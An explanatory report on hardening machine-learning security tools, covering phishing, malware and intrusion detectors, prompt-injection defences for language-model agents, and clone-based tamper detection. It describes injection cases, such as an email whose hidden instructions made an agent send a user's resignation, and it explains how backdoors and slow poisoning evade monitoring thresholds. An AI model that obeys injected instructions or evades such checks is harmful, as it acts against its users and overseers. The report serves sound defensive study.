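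Poor conditions increase false alarms. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial products on genuine users with three models of phone. Seven products kept false rejections below 3% on every phone in office light, but only one did in low light. A supplier can therefore accept little further increase in false alarms from hardening.

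Researchers have also trained single models to detect both physical and digital attacks. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average error rate of 2.10% in a 2025 competition. *DINO-VPT* (2026) uses a benchmark with a harder test, in which a model trains on only one type of attack and is then tested on the other. The digital attacks include deceptive inputs. This test is closer to what happens when attackers change methods, although the attack images do not adapt to the model.

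### Phishing and spam

A phisher controls the whole message and any web page it links to, including the wording, code, layout and logo. PGD training probably suits logos reasonably well, because the phisher supplies the image file directly and has to keep the changes small enough for the recipient to recognise the brand. Text is different because there is no equivalent of making a pixel slightly lighter. A phisher can misspell a word, replace it with a synonym or rewrite the entire message.

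Adversarial training seems to help text filters moderately. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a study in which such training raised the F1 score of a filter based on BERT, an older language model, from 86.2% to 91.7%. The F1 score alone does not show whether the filter caught more phishing or raised fewer false alarms.

It is less clear how well the protection carries over to other kinds of rewriting. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) cites research suggesting that adversarial training helps language models resist a range of attacks. But in Dyrmishi and colleagues' text experiments, training on misspellings gave only limited protection against synonym substitution.

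Language models have made it easy to rewrite phishing emails completely. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* cites a study in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT, and another in which more than 70% of phishing emails written by language models evaded detection. The messages did not need to be designed to evade the filters, because fluent writing lacks the mistakes that give away many older scams.

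Suppliers can respond to phishing emails written by language models by generating similar emails and training their filters on them. Generating these emails is much easier than producing working malware, because an email does not have to run as a program. Suppliers should use several models and kinds of prompt, since a filter may otherwise learn the style of just one. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, accordingly tests five academic and five industrial detectors on messages produced in different ways.

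Some filters prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether an email is phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models, all since superseded, on 189 phishing emails that had been rewritten to evade detection. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none. But Grok-3 was also the least accurate of the three on an ordinary mix of phishing and legitimate emails, at 88%, so it may have flagged too many emails as phishing.

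False alarms matter more in a real inbox than in a test where half the emails are phishing. Suppose a filter catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail. In the test, 5% of its alarms are false. That share rises to 32% if 10% of the mail is phishing, and to 84% if 1% is.

The same arithmetic applies to hardening. If 100 of 10,000 emails are phishing attempts, a hardened filter that catches another 5% of them stops five more. If it also wrongly flags one more legitimate email in every hundred, it adds 99 false alarms. That might be worthwhile if the filter only displays a warning, but probably not if it deletes the message.

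### Network monitoring

A network intruder can add padding to packets, split them up or delay them. The server's replies are harder to control, and some changes make the attack less effective. For example, someone guessing passwords can avoid attention by waiting a minute between guesses, but can then make only 1,440 guesses a day.

Many monitors use summaries of traffic, such as the number of packets, total bytes and average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. A feature-space attack could change the average to 300 without changing the other two numbers, which is impossible in real traffic. An intruder who added 3,000 bytes of padding to the same packets would raise the total to 8,000 and the average to 800.

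*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that these constraints limit the attacker's options, but that practical attacks have still greatly reduced the accuracy of detectors. It adds that earlier studies rarely examined why some designs fail more badly than others. Without that knowledge, a supplier has to test each design to find out how badly it fails.

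The best evidence that adversarial training helps comes from a botnet detection experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Adversarial training completely stopped a realistic attack, even when the training examples were traffic that could not occur on a real network. But they trained and tested a separate detector for each botnet, so the result does not show whether the protection would carry over to another network.

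There is good reason to doubt that a monitor hardened on one network's traffic would stay hardened on another's. Normal traffic in a hospital looks different from normal traffic in a power station, so a monitor has to distinguish normal from hostile traffic differently in each. The deepfake detectors lost their protection when the images changed, even though the attacks stayed the same. A power company that buys a hardened monitor should therefore ask the supplier to attack it using the company's own traffic, and to repeat the test when the network changes.

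### Choosing the training attack

A supplier should choose a training attack by first considering what an attacker can do to the particular tool. PGD is a poor choice for a gate with a camera, but a sensible one for a service that accepts video from a customer's computer. The same face-recognition model might need different training for each use.

If Taddeo and colleagues' standards specify only how refined the attacking model must be, a supplier could meet them by training against a very strong PGD attack and still sell a face-recognition gate that printed glasses could fool.

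## Does it help security tools built on language models?

Companies increasingly build security tools on general-purpose language models. Some of these tools sort through security alerts, explain what a suspicious script does, or check text before it reaches another AI system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review.

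All these tools are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Adversarial training can make these attacks succeed less often, but most of the low success rates come from tests in which the attacker adapted little or not at all to the defence.

### Why evidence can act as an instruction

Nothing in the program it scans can change an ordinary malware detector's task, but a language model receives its task as text. When an analyst asks whether a script is malicious, the software joins the question and the script into one sequence, and the model can tell them apart only by their wording. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) explains that a model can follow anything that reads as an instruction, wherever it appears in the sequence. *LLM-enabled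 Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as an attempt to breach the boundary between data and instructions.

The script could contain a comment telling any AI reviewer to report the script as safe. Conventional antivirus software would treat the comment as ordinary data, but a language model might follow it.

If the tool only gives verdicts, the worst result is a wrong verdict, which is another form of evasion. The risk is greater with an agent, a system whose model also takes actions such as opening files or sending messages. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A security agent that can close alerts or release quarantined files would be especially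 useful to hijack.

A common countermeasure is to delete suspicious sentences before the model reads them. That suits an agent that books travel, but in a phishing email those sentences are evidence the security tool needs. A security tool should probably raise an alert when it finds an apparent injection, since harmless programs rarely contain text addressed to an AI reviewer. It could still miss a comment that gives no instruction but falsely claims that the script is part of the company's backup system.

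### Training on written attacks

The search used in adversarial training for images is not easy to apply to text, because a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable. Developers therefore often use attacks written by people or by another language model.

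Developers can train the protected model on prompt injection attacks. Each training example combines a genuine task, a document containing an injected instruction, and a correct response that completes the task and ignores the injection. Developers can also train a separate filter on texts labelled harmful or harmless and place it in front of the model. A filter works with any model and takes less computing to update, but many filters classify a text without access to the user's request.

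As with malware, developers can train on a stored set of attacks or keep generating new ones. OpenAI generates new ones to train its Atlas browser's agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that tries to find weaknesses before criminals do. According to ITPro, the attacker learns from its successes and failures, and OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against it, prioritising attacks that still work.

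eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. Instead of drafting an out-of-office reply as it was supposed to, the agent followed those instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind. As with the repeated hardening of malware detectors, the agent learns only from attacks the automated attacker finds.

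### A filter that uses the context

An instruction to pay $500 into an account is normal in an invoice that the user wants paid, but suspicious in a restaurant review. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) presents a filter called CAD that takes this difference into account.

CAD uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each sentence in a document, it calculates an embedding of the sentence alone. It also calculates an embedding of the user's request and the document together, once with the sentence and once without it, and subtracts one from the other to measure what the sentence adds. A small neural network uses the sentence's embedding and this difference, each 1,024 numbers long, to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious. If the probability is above 50%, CAD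 deletes the sentence before the agent reads the document.

Liu and colleagues measured how well an agent worked behind each filter. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging and travel, and AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and tools that did not appear in CAD's training data. The fixed attack always used standard wording. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the injected text over six rounds, using the result of each attempt. The main results are for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

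| Filter | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: fixed attack succeeds | AgentDojo: adaptive attack succeeds | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
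| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| CAD, no adversarial training | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Protect AI's filter prevented the agent from completing any AgentDyn tasks. CAD had the lowest adaptive attack success rates of these filters and interfered less with ordinary work than PIGuard or Protect AI's filter.

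Against an agent with no filter, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed attack (52.5% compared with 59.6%). A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the adaptive figures are probably too low.

### Embeddings or paraphrases

Liu and colleagues then hardened CAD in two ways. The first used a feature-space attack, which altered the embeddings of malicious sentences directly. It moved each number in the embedding by up to a quarter of the average size, in the direction that made the sentence look more harmless to the filter. The result might not correspond to any possible sentence. The second used a language model to write up to 21 paraphrases of each malicious instruction before training began. These were real text, but the model did not tailor them to CAD.

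They also varied how much weight the attacks had in training. The table shows two of the settings they tried.

| Training | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: adaptive attack succeeds | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Altered embeddings, 1% weight | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
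| Paraphrases, 1% weight | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Altered embeddings, 5% weight | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, 5% weight | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The two methods gave similar results, whereas feature-space training did almost nothing for the Windows malware detector that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested. This may be because rewording a sentence changes its embedding only moderately, so the altered embeddings resemble those of real paraphrases. By contrast, the realistic malware attack made far larger changes than the feature-space attacks.

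Liu and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks from reaching zero on AgentDojo as modest. That seems generous, since the agent completed over a quarter fewer tasks than it did with the unhardened filter. On AgentDyn, the same setting made the agent almost useless. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Making the unhardened filter less strict should have helped the agent, but its completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to 23.3%.

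The drop in completed tasks also depended heavily on the type of work. With altered embeddings at 1% weight, the adaptive attack's success rate in the messaging tasks fell from 14.3% to 6.3%, and the agent still completed nearly as many tasks under attack. In the travel tasks, the attack's success rate fell by only one percentage point, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 50.0% to 24.1%. A supplier should therefore choose the setting by testing it on the kind of documents the customer handles. For a security tool, these would be alerts, scripts and hostile emails, which are full of sentences that look malicious.

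### Twelve defences against a stronger attacker

Six rounds of rewriting is a weak test. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used much more computing power to attack twelve published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. They tested whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, but did not try to measure the resources needed to break it.

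Three of the defences train the protected model on attacks. At least four others use a specially trained detector.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Adds markers or reminders to the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds text to the prompt, optimised against known attacks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
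| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a detector model a hidden test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Their success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

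Nasr and colleagues generally kept each defence's original test, such as whether an agent carried out the attacker's task or whether a model produced a particular phrase. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can fool an automatic grader without achieving anything. Since the tests differed, PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is a better defence than MetaSecAlign. They tested two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, which are a different problem from hostile documents because it is the user who tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

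The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search. Tests of a defence should therefore include human attackers, at least for now.

Both studies tested PIGuard and Protect AI's filter, but their results differ widely. The adaptive attack by Liu and colleagues got past Protect AI's filter 16.0% of the time on AgentDojo, while the one by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time. The studies protected different models, and Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the filter's confidence score, which a supplier could hide. But much of the gap probably comes from the strength of the attack, so CAD's low rates might not hold against an attacker with the resources that Nasr and colleagues used.

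Adversarial training could still work for language models. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the three trained models to earlier failures with images, where training on stored or weak attacks also gave little protection. They say the method gives meaningful robustness only when training keeps searching for new attacks on the current model, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's continuous training follows that approach.

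### What developers have measured

The newest models do much better on fixed attacks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single try and 1.0% of the time with 15 tries. With 15 tries, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

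In this non-adaptive test, the security firm Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks that people had written for public contests, choosing ones that had worked on several models. Anthropic notes that the models targeted in those contests usually do worse, because contestants tailored their attacks to them, and it leaves such models out of the comparison. The 1.0% therefore measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks written for other models, whereas someone attacking a particular security tool could tailor the attack to it.

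Changing the test can also change the result considerably. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 tries, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September its rate was 4.8%, on a version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The model was the same, so the new scenarios and attacks probably account for most of the increase.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used other software tools. A security tool that reads alerts or code is more like the last two. But these tests measure harmful actions, such as leaking private data, whereas a security tool can fail just by giving a wrong verdict.

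The rates also do not show how much of the improvement is due to adversarial training, because newer models may be better at recognising that an instruction does not come from the user even without it. Liu and colleagues observe that the strongest models are getting better at distinguishing injected text, but expect high prices to push many buyers towards cheaper models that are still vulnerable. These buyers may well include companies that process millions of alerts a day.

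OpenAI is more cautious about the long term. It calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem" on its safeguards page. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Does partial protection help?

An imperfect defence can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, and a lower success rate means an attacker needs more attempts. How much this helps depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

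If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

| Chance per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

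If each try is ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. That could deter someone who has to build and test a new piece of malware each time, but it would hardly trouble a phisher who can send another thousand emails for almost nothing.

Real tries are not independent, and success usually rises more slowly than the table suggests. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try while the model was operating a computer through the screen. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent tries would succeed about 98% of the time, but the actual success rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The attack apparently almost never works on some tasks and works within a few tries on others.

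Bayoumi and colleagues found the same pattern in jailbreaks against two small models, using defences that need no training. On one model, their best defence let through 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks, but 45.0% when the attacker had ten tries. Ten independent tries, each with a 9.7% chance of success, would have given 64%. Most of the increase came from trying repeatedly. In a sample of 100 harmful requests, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the model's replies and on 41 when it could not, so hiding information from attackers may not help much.

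Repeated tries can also change which defence looks better. On the other model, the fixed attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against two defences, 8.0% and 7.0%. After ten tries the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%, so a buyer who relied on the fixed test could have chosen the defence that failed almost twice as often.

The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 5 of about 7,100 runs, or 0.07%, which is low enough to make a practical difference. If that rate held and the tries were independent, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of success in 100 tries and about a 50% chance in 1,000. But with only five successes, the true rate could easily be twice as high, and attacks tailored to the model would probably succeed more often.

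These calculations assume that the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, but each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to about 17%. Partial protection is therefore much more useful when someone is watching for failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues argue that language-model applications now lack this kind of monitoring more than they lack better models.

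## What can a cloned reference system reveal?

Partial protection is more useful when someone notices the failed attacks. To detect them, the 2019 proposal relies on a clone, a second copy of the deployed system that the supplier keeps in controlled conditions. Comparing the two can reveal that someone has changed the deployed system, but not that an input has caused an error, because an identical copy gives the same wrong output.

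No one appears to have published a trial of a clone running beside a deployed security tool, so the evidence comes from related methods.

### How the comparison would work

Taddeo and colleagues outline a procedure in which the supplier regularly attacks the clone to establish a baseline. Graded alerts go out when the deployed system departs from that baseline by more than the divergence threshold. The article does not define the grades, but the supplier of a malware detector might log a single differing verdict, send ten in an hour to an analyst, and switch to a backup detector after a hundred.

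Engineers have long compared two systems in this way. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs ran on separate processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay. Swedish State Railways used a similar system around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two programs disagreed. But these systems compared two different programs doing the same task, whereas a clone is the same program. The 2019 article also does not specify whether the clone receives the same inputs as the original.

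That omission matters because the two systems may examine different files. If the deployed detector flags 3% of customers' files in a week, while the clone flags 60% of the files in an attack exercise, the difference doesn't show whether tampering occurred.

The supplier could solve this by sending every live input to the clone as well. That covers everything the deployed system receives, but it doubles the computing and exposes the clone to hostile files, so the supplier no longer fully controls the clone's conditions. It could instead send the exercise inputs to the deployed system, which takes less computing but covers only the inputs the supplier thought of.

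The article also does not specify how often to refresh the clone. If the deployed system learns from new data, an old clone becomes a poor guide to how that system should behave. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) examines whether copies that differ from the original in training data or algorithm still behave similarly enough to count as trustworthy. An old clone is a similar case, because it lacks the data the deployed system has since learned from. Refreshing the clone removes this difference, but also copies any damage an attacker has already done.

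### Which attacks would show up

The table assumes that the supplier sends every live input to both systems.

| Event | Deployed system | Clone | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone submits a deceptive input | Wrong verdict | Same wrong verdict | No |
| An attacker planted a backdoor before the copying | Trigger works | Trigger works | No |
| An attacker tampers with the deployed model after the copying | Some verdicts change | No change | Yes, on the affected inputs |
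| The deployed system learns from poisoned data | Some verdicts change | No change until the next refresh | Yes, on the affected inputs |
| The deployed system learns from good data | Some verdicts change | No change until the next refresh | Yes |

The first row is a problem for the 2019 argument. Glasses that fool a face-recognition gate, one of the article's examples, would also fool a clone of the gate's model. A clone of Cylance's product would also have classified the malware with added video-game text as safe.

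A clone would be most useful against tampering after deployment. An attacker who breaks into the customer's network might replace the model with one that has a backdoor, and ordinary performance figures would probably not reveal the change. In *AntidoteRT*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied three image classifiers with a backdoor triggered by a small white square. Their accuracy on clean images was normal, at 82% to 99%, but the trigger worked 94% to 98% of the time.

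If the clone received the live inputs, its verdict would differ from the live system's the first time the attacker used the trigger, even if the supplier did not know what the trigger was. But this works only if a single differing verdict raises an alert. If an alert required differing verdicts on 1% of the day's files, one backdoored file in a million would go unnoticed.

### Can the threshold be zero?

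Taddeo and colleagues think a zero threshold could work for a system that its supplier built in-house and trained adversarially. This seems right for a model that never changes, since identical copies should give the same answer to the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking an AI provider's work by recomputing parts of it in protected hardware. It found that meaningful tampering with a model's parameters changed its outputs by several orders of magnitude more than rounding did.

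However, the 2019 article is about systems that keep learning. Suppose a detector scans a million files a day and, because of legitimate learning, disagrees with its clone on 0.1% of them. That produces 1,000 false alerts a day. If the comparison also detects five real attacks, only about 0.5% of the alerts are real. Checking every alert, at five minutes each, would take about 84 hours a day.

| Harmless disagreement | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
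|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 33% |

Even 0.1% may be optimistic. In the Android tests by Ghiani and colleagues, updated detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware that the previous version had caught. Ordinary updates can therefore change many verdicts, although these figures cover only malware and most of a customer's files are harmless.

The other two defences, in-house development and adversarial training, would probably not help, because neither stops a detector from changing its verdicts as it learns. If they prevent some real attacks, an even larger share of the remaining alerts will be false.

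A zero threshold therefore suits a system that changes only when the supplier releases a new version. The supplier can then replace the clone at each release and treat any difference that appears between releases as suspicious.

### Letting both copies learn

The supplier could instead train the clone on the same new data as the deployed system, but the clone would then learn from any poisoned data too. The two systems could also come to differ by chance, because training is partly random. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) note that the order of the data, random changes to training examples and noise in the hardware can all make two honest training runs produce different models.

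Their study probably comes closest to testing the clone idea, although it compares models during training. A customer hires one cloud provider to train a model and divides the work into short stages. At randomly chosen stages, the customer gives several other providers the same starting model and task, then measures how much the returned models differ. Models from honest providers should be similar, while one from a provider that also trained in a backdoor should stand out. Keeping the stages short limits the differences that arise by chance.

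In a test where half the providers were malicious and each inserted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It also worked with as few as three providers. But Jia and colleagues assume that some providers are honest and that the malicious ones neither cooperate nor use identical backdoors. The method also would not reveal poison in the customer's own data, since every honest provider would learn from it.

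The honest providers make a good reference because the attacker does not control them. A clone lacks this independence if the supplier keeps refreshing it from the deployed system, since anyone who corrupts the deployed system also corrupts the next clone.

### Slow poisoning

An attacker can exploit these refreshes by working slowly. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of an intruder who gradually trains an intrusion detector to classify the intruder's presence on a network as normal (Hoffman, 2021).

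Suppose the supplier refreshes the clone every week and sets the alert threshold at 1%. An attacker poisons the deployed system's training data so that its verdicts change on another 0.5% of inputs each week. The difference from the latest clone never exceeds 0.5%, so the change triggers no alert. If the changes accumulate without overlapping, after a year the system's verdicts differ from its original ones on 26% of inputs.

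A clone that the supplier never refreshed would reveal the attack in the third week, when the difference reached 1.5%. But if legitimate learning changed 0.3% of verdicts a week, the same clone would raise a false alarm in the fourth week without any attack. Raising the threshold to allow for a year of legitimate change would let the attacker cause the same amount of change without raising an alarm.

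The supplier could keep a recent clone to reveal sudden changes and an old one to show how much the system had changed in total. Someone would still have to work out whether the changes were legitimate.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) also keeps an old reference. It assumes the first version of a model was trained only on trusted data, and treats each later update as a new program to test before release. The test examines how the model's internal behaviour has changed, using a small set of clean examples from the new data. Someone has to vet those examples, which is much less work than vetting all the new data.

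### How far poisoning can move a detector

Small shifts do not always add up as they do in the example above. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can move one simple kind of detector. The detector represents each web request as a point and flags any new request that is more than a fixed distance, the radius, from the centre of the requests it has learned from.

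The attacker wants to send a request just outside the radius. To prepare, the attacker sends requests just inside it, on the side nearest the planned attack. The detector accepts them as normal and learns from them, which pulls the centre towards the attack until the attack falls within the radius.

If the detector gives its training data the weight of n requests and the attacker supplies all the new data, i poisoned requests move the centre by i/n radii. If n is 1,000, the attacker needs 180 requests to move it by 0.18 radii. A detector that never discards old data is harder to move far, but the attacker would still need only about 197 requests for a shift this small.

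The result is very different if the attacker supplies only part of the new data. Call the attacker's share ν. The expected shift can then never exceed

ν / (1 − ν) radii,

however long the attack continues. On average, each new request from the attacker pushes the centre outwards by 1/n radii, while each harmless one pulls it back by D/n, where D is the current shift. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives the limit. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, one with 15% by 0.18, and one with half by a full radius.

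Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack. Depending on the type, an attacker would have had to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the training data to get the attack accepted. In a simulation of the attack that required 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

The limit holds for this type of detector if harmless traffic does not drift. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all harmless requests. In practice, moving the centre leaves some of them outside the radius, where they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the system return to a safe earlier state and temporarily stop learning if the false positive rate exceeds a set level. With that level at 0.5%, an attacker who controls 15% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.182 radii, compared with 0.176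 in the simpler case.

Under these conditions the weekly shifts in the earlier example would shrink and eventually stop, well before the end of the year if the attacker's share was small. But if harmless traffic is changing, it no longer pulls the centre back to a fixed place. The attacker's share also depends on how busy the site is. To reach a 15.2% share, an attacker needs about 179 requests a day on a site that gets 1,000 harmless ones, but about 1.8 million on a site that gets ten million.

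The safeguard also suggests another use for a clone. A copy from before the attack gives the supplier something safe to restore.

### A stable score can hide the damage

Malware detectors can be vulnerable to much smaller amounts of poisoned training data when the attacker's files are also mislabelled. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs to evade detection. They then added some of these programs to a detector's training data to simulate a supplier that collects new files and labels them with another detector. If the altered malware also fools that other detector, it enters the training data labelled as harmless.

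When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a supplier that tracked only this score would not have noticed the problem.

A clone that received live inputs might not have revealed the poisoning either. The detector's verdict changed on roughly two-thirds of the altered malware. If one live file in 1,000 were altered this way, the poisoning would make the two systems disagree on about 0.07% of files, far below a 1% threshold. The attack exercises that Taddeo and colleagues call for would reveal it if they included similar alterations and the supplier also ran them on the deployed system.

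With correct labels, the same files instead made the detector harder to evade. This remained true, apart from minor fluctuations, when 10% of the added files were mislabelled, but with 20% mislabelled, evasion was significantly higher than before. The supplier can therefore tolerate some labelling errors, but it needs to know roughly how common they are.

The figure of 92.8% comes from a narrow collection of 17 malware families with many similar files. The detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the researchers' other, more varied collection, so its F1 score of 0.996 is weak evidence of how well it would work in real use. On the varied collection, 72.9% of the altered malware evaded the detector before any poisoning, which left less room for the rate to rise. The researchers also did not check that the altered programs still worked. The result shows that a detector's score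 can stay stable despite serious damage, but not that 0.5% would be enough to poison a commercial product.

### Fixed tests and file checks

A supplier can get some of the benefits of a clone more simply by keeping a fixed set of test inputs, including known attacks, and regularly running them through the deployed system. An unchanging clone would always give the same answers to these tests, so the supplier can store those answers instead of running the clone. Storing the correct answers is better still, because the tests will then also reveal mistakes that both systems would make.

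Comparing the results with the correct answers, or with those of the first trusted version, also prevents weekly refreshes from masking slow poisoning. The main weakness is that a fixed test set is unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger. An attacker who obtains the set can also avoid changing the system's answers to it. The supplier should therefore keep the set secret and add new attacks as they appear.

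A file check is usually a simpler way to detect tampering with stored models than a clone. The supplier calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with a trusted record. It can also sign the file digitally to show where it came from. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that automatically downloads the newest version of its model. An attacker who breaks into the model store can replace that version with a backdoored one, which the system will install at the next restart. Checking the signature and checksum before loading the model would prevent this, unless the attacker could also change the trusted record or use the signing key.

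These checks do not produce false alerts from rounding or legitimate learning, and they can run without slowing a system down much. *Sentry* (2025), for example, checks models and datasets as a computer loads them, with a small overhead. It covers tampering in transit, on the user's storage and at a compromised hub that distributes models. It does not cover changes to a model already in the graphics processor's memory, and it assumes that the provider who signs the files is secure.

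A valid signature shows only that the supplier approved the file. A model trained on poisoned data before the supplier signed it will pass the signature check. A clone could reveal changes to a running model, or to the software that prepares its inputs, which a check on the model file would miss.

### Reference models of a different design

None of these checks reveals a new deceptive input, because the deployed system is still working as its supplier released it. A reference model of a different design might reveal one, since an input that fools one model may not fool the other.

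Košťál and Jureček found some support for this. Programs altered to evade EMBER, a widely used research detector, did poorly against leading antivirus products. They also cite earlier tests of AMG, one of their attack tools, which evaded EMBER 53.8% of the time, MalConv 11.4%, and commercial products 2.3% on average. A supplier that used EMBER with MalConv as a reference could therefore have caught many of the altered files by checking where the two detectors disagreed.

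Other attacks carry over better. In the REPLICANT tests on Android malware, 43.3% of the apps that had fooled one detector also fooled another without further changes. An attacker who knows about both models can also keep altering a file until it fools both.

Hoffman recommends diversity and redundancy in security systems, but warns that models with different training may learn the same misleading patterns. For instance, if many harmless programs in the training data contain text from a popular video game, two models of different designs may both learn to treat that text as a sign of safety.

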